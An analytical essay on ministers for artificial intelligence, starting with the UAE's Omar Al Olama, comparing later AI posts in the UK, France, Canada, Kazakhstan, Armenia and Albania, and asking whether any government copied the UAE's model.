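Much of the best evidence that the UAE could carry out AI projects as well as plan them comes from Abu Dhabi. In October 2019 the emirate announced the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, a graduate university that partly filled the gap Halaweh had found. Sultan Al Jaber, the minister of state who also ran Adnoc, chaired its board, and Al Olama was not a founding trustee. The Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, released the Falcon language models in 2023. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national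 security adviser, chairs G42, the emirate's main AI company. When Fortune asked Al Olama how such a small country could compete with the United States and China, he first cited its computing power per person, and companies such as G42 had assembled much of that computing power. Al Olama may have helped these projects by promoting the UAE to foreign researchers and investors, but other people led them and controlled their funding.

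Al Olama's part in spreading AI through government is larger but harder to measure. In June 2024 Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, approved 22 chief AI officers for the emirate's government bodies. Dubai made this decision, not the federal AI Office, though Al Olama's position at the Dubai Future Foundation linked him to the emirate's AI plans. In 2025 he told a Dubai conference that the government would evaluate every department on how effectively it used AI, according to Circuit's *UAE pushes artificial intelligence use in all government agencies* (2025). NorvanReports quotes him as saying that failure would mean "deploying robot dogs and gimmicks" that don't improve people's lives. Published results from the evaluations would let outsiders apply that standard.

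The UAE's next "first" was closer to a gimmick. In June 2025 Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed, rather than Al Olama, announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. *World's First AI Government Minister to Join Cabinet in Dubai in 2026*, a Ground News page that collects other outlets' headlines, shows how the press exaggerated the system's role by calling an adviser a minister. The system may give useful advice, but the cabinet deliberates in secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has changed any decision.

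The record is weakest on law, where Simmons & Simmons had asked for progress. Al Olama had said in December 2017 that drafting AI laws was the main purpose of his post. In September 2021 he announced a federal data protection law, which the government issued later that year. Dubai's international financial centre, which has its own commercial laws, added rules in 2023 for AI systems that process personal data. In 2024 the federal government published a non-binding charter of 12 principles for AI. The 2017 strategy had promised a law on the safe use of AI, but at the end of 2025 the UAE still had no general AI law.

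Al Olama gained a more powerful institution only in 2026. On 14 June Sheikh Mohammed approved an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority* says it is intended to bring public data, AI and digital government into "a single national ecosystem". Hit 96.7's *Dubai launches federal body for AI and data* (2026) reports that the authority will absorb Al Olama's office, the digital government section of the telecommunications regulator, and the UAE Data Office. Al Olama will lead it, according to Global Government Forum's *UAE creates dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) adds that it reports directly to the cabinet and will combine oversight of AI with data regulation.

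The merger of three organisations into one addresses The New Arab's complaint about size. It also suggests that the original office was too small for its task, because responsibility for AI, data and digital services had remained divided for more than eight years. Al Olama is still not the most senior official in charge of AI policy. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed renamed an existing committee of ministers the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE creates Federal Authority to lead AI, data & digital government* (2026). Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a brother of the President, chairs the council, which reviews policies and legislation across the federal government.

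## Did other countries copy the UAE?

At least seven other countries have put AI in a minister's title since 2017, but there is little evidence that any of them copied the UAE. Showing that one did would require a similarly designed post and some sign that its creators had the UAE in mind. Creating the post later isn't enough, because governments facing the same technology can reach the same idea on their own.

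Al Olama's original post came with a full cabinet seat and a small office, and its title named only AI. In July 2020 it became a combined portfolio, so a government that later created a post for "AI and digital" could in principle have been copying the UAE too.

### AI ministers outside the UAE

Most of the later ministers share AI with another subject, and several are junior ministers in someone else's department.

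| Country | Minister and title | Date | Rank | AI alone in title? | Ministry or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Omar Al Olama, Minister of State for AI | October 2017 | Full cabinet member | Yes, until July 2020 | Small AI Office |
| UK | Viscount Camrose, Minister for AI and Intellectual Property | March 2023 | Junior minister | No | Science and technology department |
| France | Clara Chappaz, Secretary of State for AI and Digital Affairs | September 2024 | Junior minister | No | Under the research ministry, later the economy ministry |
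| Ireland | Niamh Smyth, Minister of State for Trade Promotion, AI and Digital Transformation | January 2025 | Junior minister | No | Enterprise department |
| Canada | Evan Solomon, Minister of AI and Digital Innovation | 13 May 2025 | Full cabinet member | No | Existing innovation department |
| UK | Kanishka Narayan, Minister for AI and Online Safety | 7 September 2025 | Junior minister | No | Science and technology department |
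| Kazakhstan | Zhaslan Madiyev, Minister of AI and Digital Development | 29 September 2025 | Deputy prime minister | No | Full ministry |
| Japan | Kimi Onoda, minister for AI strategy, economic security and other subjects | October 2025 | Full cabinet member | No | Cabinet Office |
| UK | Kanishka Narayan, Minister for AI | 20 July 2026 | Minister of state, attends cabinet | Yes | Shared by two departments |
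| Armenia | Davit Tadevosyan, Minister of High-Tech Industry and AI | August 2026 (vote to rename ministry) | Full cabinet member | No | Full ministry |

Britain has had several AI ministers, and accounts differ on who was first. Sencicle (2026) names Kanishka Narayan in *Narayan appointed UK's first Minister for AI*. But UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Under Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Intellectual Property)* (2023) shows that Viscount Camrose already had AI in his title. CITMA, the trade mark attorneys' professional body, called his role "newly created" in *Peer appointed as IP Minister* (2023). He left in July 2024, according to his government profile, *Viscount Camrose*. His successor, Feryal Clark, had a "substantially wider" role that included digital public services and cybersecurity (CITMA, *Feryal Clark appointed Minister with responsibility for IP*). Narayan replaced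 Clark in September 2025, and in July 2026 he became the first to have AI alone in his title and to attend cabinet.

France added AI to an existing digital post. Clara Chappaz held it first as a secretary of state and then, from December 2024, as a minister delegate, a higher rank of junior minister. Digital State's *Ukraine steps into the global AI governance club*, on a Ukrainian government site, shortens her title to "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence", making the French post look more like the UAE's than it was.

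Canada's Evan Solomon, a former television host, got a full cabinet seat. Android Central's *Canada gets its first ever Federal Minister dedicated to AI* describes an AI section inside the long-standing innovation ministry. That is closer to the truth than Lin's statement, in *Canada appoints first AI minister*, that Solomon would chair a newly formed AI ministry.

Kazakhstan has a full AI ministry, but most of it existed before it took that name. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed a decree on 18 September 2025 that turned the existing digital ministry into the AI ministry and moved its innovation work elsewhere, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Restructures Digital Ministry*. Zhaslan Madiyev had run the old ministry since May 2024, according to his official biography (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Deputy Prime minister*). He kept his job, with a new title and a promotion to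 deputy prime minister. The website of Kazakhstan's Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development lists committees for aerospace, information security, telecommunications and public services.

Armenia also renamed an existing ministry. Its parliament approved the change by 64 votes to 26, according to ARKA's *Three ministries renamed in Armenia*, and the ministry was using its new name, the Ministry of High-Tech Industry and Artificial Intelligence, by October 2026. Some lists of AI ministers include Taiwan, but both the ministry it opened in August 2022 and the minister's title are for "digital affairs".

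### Why most of the posts came after ChatGPT

For more than five years, the UAE seems to have had the world's only AI minister. Spain came closest to appointing a second in January 2020, when Carme Artigas became secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, but Spanish secretaries of state rank below ministers and do not sit in the cabinet.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Camrose took office just over three months later. Apolitical's *The Government AI 100* (2026), a list of public servants working on AI, says generative AI "quickly became a litmus test for governments". Capacity's *The changing role of AI leaders as global priorities evolve* (2026) links more recent changes to cyber threats and more capable models.

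This timing makes it less likely that other countries copied the UAE. Dozens of governments published AI strategies between 2017 and 2022 but left AI with existing ministers instead of following the UAE's example. Halaweh's forecast of AI ministries elsewhere is still consistent with the timing, because he expected governments to respond to the importance of AI itself.

The reasons that governments gave were mostly about their own economies and administrations:

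- **Canada** had strong AI research but was slow to commercialise it, and had fallen from fourth to eighth in the Global AI Index, according to Global Finance. AI had previously belonged largely to the industry portfolio.
- **Kazakhstan** needed to restructure "the entire system of public administration" to join a new technological order, Tokayev said in a speech quoted in Fergana's *Kazakhstan Establishes Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development*. He wanted a specialist with the rank of deputy prime minister to lead the work. The ministry's main task was to use AI to modernise the economy, according to Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan establishes Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development* (2025).
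- **Armenia** needed institutions to deal with a technology that was already part of everyday life, Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan told Armenpress. He cited the country's three supercomputing centres and expected the renamed ministry to include an AI office. His justice minister presented the change as modernising public administration, in Armenpress' *National Assembly considers renaming three ministries*.
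- **The UK** government told Parliament that science and AI increasingly affected every area of policy and should not be isolated from the rest, according to Computer Weekly.

Narayan gave a further reason, also used by Al Olama, which was the title's value as a signal. He said Prime Minister Andy Burnham's invitation to attend cabinet was "a sign of his deep commitment to AI's importance" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK's first cabinet-level AI minister*). Any government could discover that value without copying the UAE.

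### The British proposal of 2017

In findings dated 6 December 2017, seven weeks after Sheikh Mohammed announced the UAE's post on Twitter, a cross-party group of British parliamentarians recommended that Britain create its own Minister for AI (APPG AI, 2017). The minister would sit in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government.

The document doesn't mention the UAE. The group had produced a report on international examples that year, so its members may well have known about Al Olama, but they based their case on British circumstances. The government was creating several new bodies, including an Office for AI, an AI Council and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, and the group wanted one minister to coordinate them. The minister would also promote AI across government and the country, maintain public trust and keep Britain competitive.

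The UK government did not create an AI minister. Computer Weekly reported in 2018 that it relied instead on the Office for AI and outside advisers such as Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. The business and digital departments shared responsibility for AI policy. *AI in the UK*, the government's reply to a House of Lords report, carries the names of both departments and the Office.

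In 2026, Burnham placed an AI minister partly in the Cabinet Office. The post resembled the group's 2017 proposal at least as closely as it resembled Al Olama's job, though there is no sign that he was following that proposal either.

### Is there any evidence of influence?

Narayan's second post is the closest of the later ones to the UAE's original design. AI is the only subject in his title, he runs no ministry of his own, and he is supposed to spread AI through government. Both men's titles include "Minister of State", but this means little because Britain has long used the term for the rank below secretary of state. Narayan is also responsible for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities. Al Olama's official duties included nothing similar.

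A statement from any of these governments crediting the UAE is hard to find, but journalists have made the connection. Lin's report on Solomon opens with the UAE's appointment, which it places six years earlier (the actual gap was seven and a half years). Asia-Plus compares the UAE post to Kazakhstan's ministry, and *यी हुन् एआई मन्त्री बनाउने देश* (2026), an article on the Nepali news site Ekantipur, lists the UAE among countries with AI ministers. But *Kanishka Narayan named UK's first cabinet-level AI minister* (Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty, 2026) cites France and Canada as Britain's predecessors and omits the UAE. These articles show which posts reporters knew about, but they aren't evidence of what the governments considered.

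Kazakhstan is the country most likely to have been influenced by the UAE without anyone recording it. Its government worked on a national supercomputer with Presight, a subsidiary of the Abu Dhabi company G42, so its officials knew the UAE's AI programme firsthand. But President Tokayev chose a large ministry under a deputy prime minister, which is very different from the UAE's small office under a minister of state.

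Analysts treat the UAE as a possible model. The Atlantic Council's *The new playbook for AI leadership* (2026) discusses the conditions for replicating its approach to AI, but it was published after most of the other countries' AI posts had been created. The UAE may have made the title easier for other governments to imagine and defend, but the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Albania's software minister

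Albania's "AI minister" is an AI system. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual assistant from the government's online services portal, as a member of his cabinet. According to Ekantipur, its job was to monitor public tenders and keep corruption out of government contracts while it continued to answer citizens' questions on the portal.

The opposition called the appointment a "propaganda fantasy" and said it would go to court. The government responded in part with a video in which Diella's avatar said it was hurt that people had called it unconstitutional for not being human. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician remained accountable for its work.

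Diella does not count as an AI minister like the UAE's, because it is an AI system that Albania gave a task in procurement, not a person responsible for AI. It is closer to the advisory AI member that Sheikh Mohammed had announced for the UAE cabinet three months earlier, but there is no evidence that Rama copied that either.

### Governments without an AI minister

Most governments still have no AI minister. The most common alternative is to leave AI with a digital or industry minister. In Singapore, for example, Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, is responsible for AI. This keeps AI under the same minister as data and online services and avoids a reorganisation, but the minister may give AI less attention than a dedicated one would.

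In 2019, Saudi Arabia created a separate authority, the Saudi Data and AI Authority, with staff and responsibility for government data as well as AI. The UAE added a similar body only in 2026. An authority can build expertise that remains when the minister changes, though it still needs political support when other ministries resist.

In the United States, President Trump appointed an adviser, making the venture capitalist David Sacks the White House's first AI and cryptocurrency "czar", according to Android Central's report on Canada. An adviser can start quickly and speak for the president, but has no department to carry out decisions and depends on the president's continued interest.

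### One subject or several?

Narayan's two posts show what a government gains and loses by giving AI its own minister. In the first, he was responsible for AI opportunities, the AI Security Institute, intellectual property, semiconductors, "Tech for Growth" and online safety, according to the government's role page, *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State (Minister for AI and Online Safety)*. Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty report that some unnamed critics thought this remit was too broad.

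The complaint was reasonable, because online safety required a good deal of work that had little to do with the rest of his portfolio. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* describes new regulations on cyberflashing and on encouraging self-harm, a media literacy plan and a consultation on children's use of social media.

Narayan's junior rank was another problem. Transformer's *Britain's new AI minister actually 'gets' AI* asked how much influence he could have while Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, kept overall responsibility. It said Clark had "made little impression" on AI policy but expected Narayan to do better because of his technical background.

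Burnham addressed both problems in July 2026 by taking online safety away from Narayan and inviting him to cabinet. Narayan's official profile, *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*, now lists 14 responsibilities, including robotics, semiconductors, public sector adoption and a new AI Economics Institute. He has more responsibilities than before, but almost all of them concern AI or the hardware and data it needs.

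Supporters of the change emphasised access. Mark Boost, who runs the cloud computing company Civo, said an AI minister with cabinet authority could "break down cross-Whitehall silos", according to ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*. His company stands to gain from government spending on AI, but his argument is sound, because a minister who hears about a hospital or policing project while colleagues are still discussing it has a better chance of changing it. Al Olama had made a similar case to TIME.

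The case against is that Burnham abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) at the same time. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, published by the Institute for Government, Dunlop argues that AI is an "expansive and ill-defined policy area". DSIT could consider it alongside other technologies and the government's digital strategy. Narayan now works across two departments, and neither has the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's AI incubator. Dunlop also points out that the service struggled to change other departments when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being close to the prime minister may not be enough.

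Dods adds that a secretary of state with a department and a budget used to oversee AI, whereas Narayan attends cabinet but isn't a full member and doesn't control departmental spending. His authority over the new AI Taskforce is also unclear, because he leads it but Lord Vallance, a former science minister, chairs it and reports directly to the prime minister. Two weeks after the reorganisation, a committee of MPs wrote to three secretaries of state to raise concerns about ministerial portfolios, according to Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026).

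Much of this criticism concerns the loss of the department, but Burnham could have kept DSIT and promoted Narayan to dedicated minister inside it, much as Tokayev promoted Madiyev. The British case therefore supports separating AI from online safety more clearly than separating AI from digital government. AI in public services depends on government data and on the officials who run digital systems. Even the parliamentarians who proposed a dedicated minister in 2017 thought it "irrational" to separate data governance from AI governance, and put data first among the minister's six policy areas.
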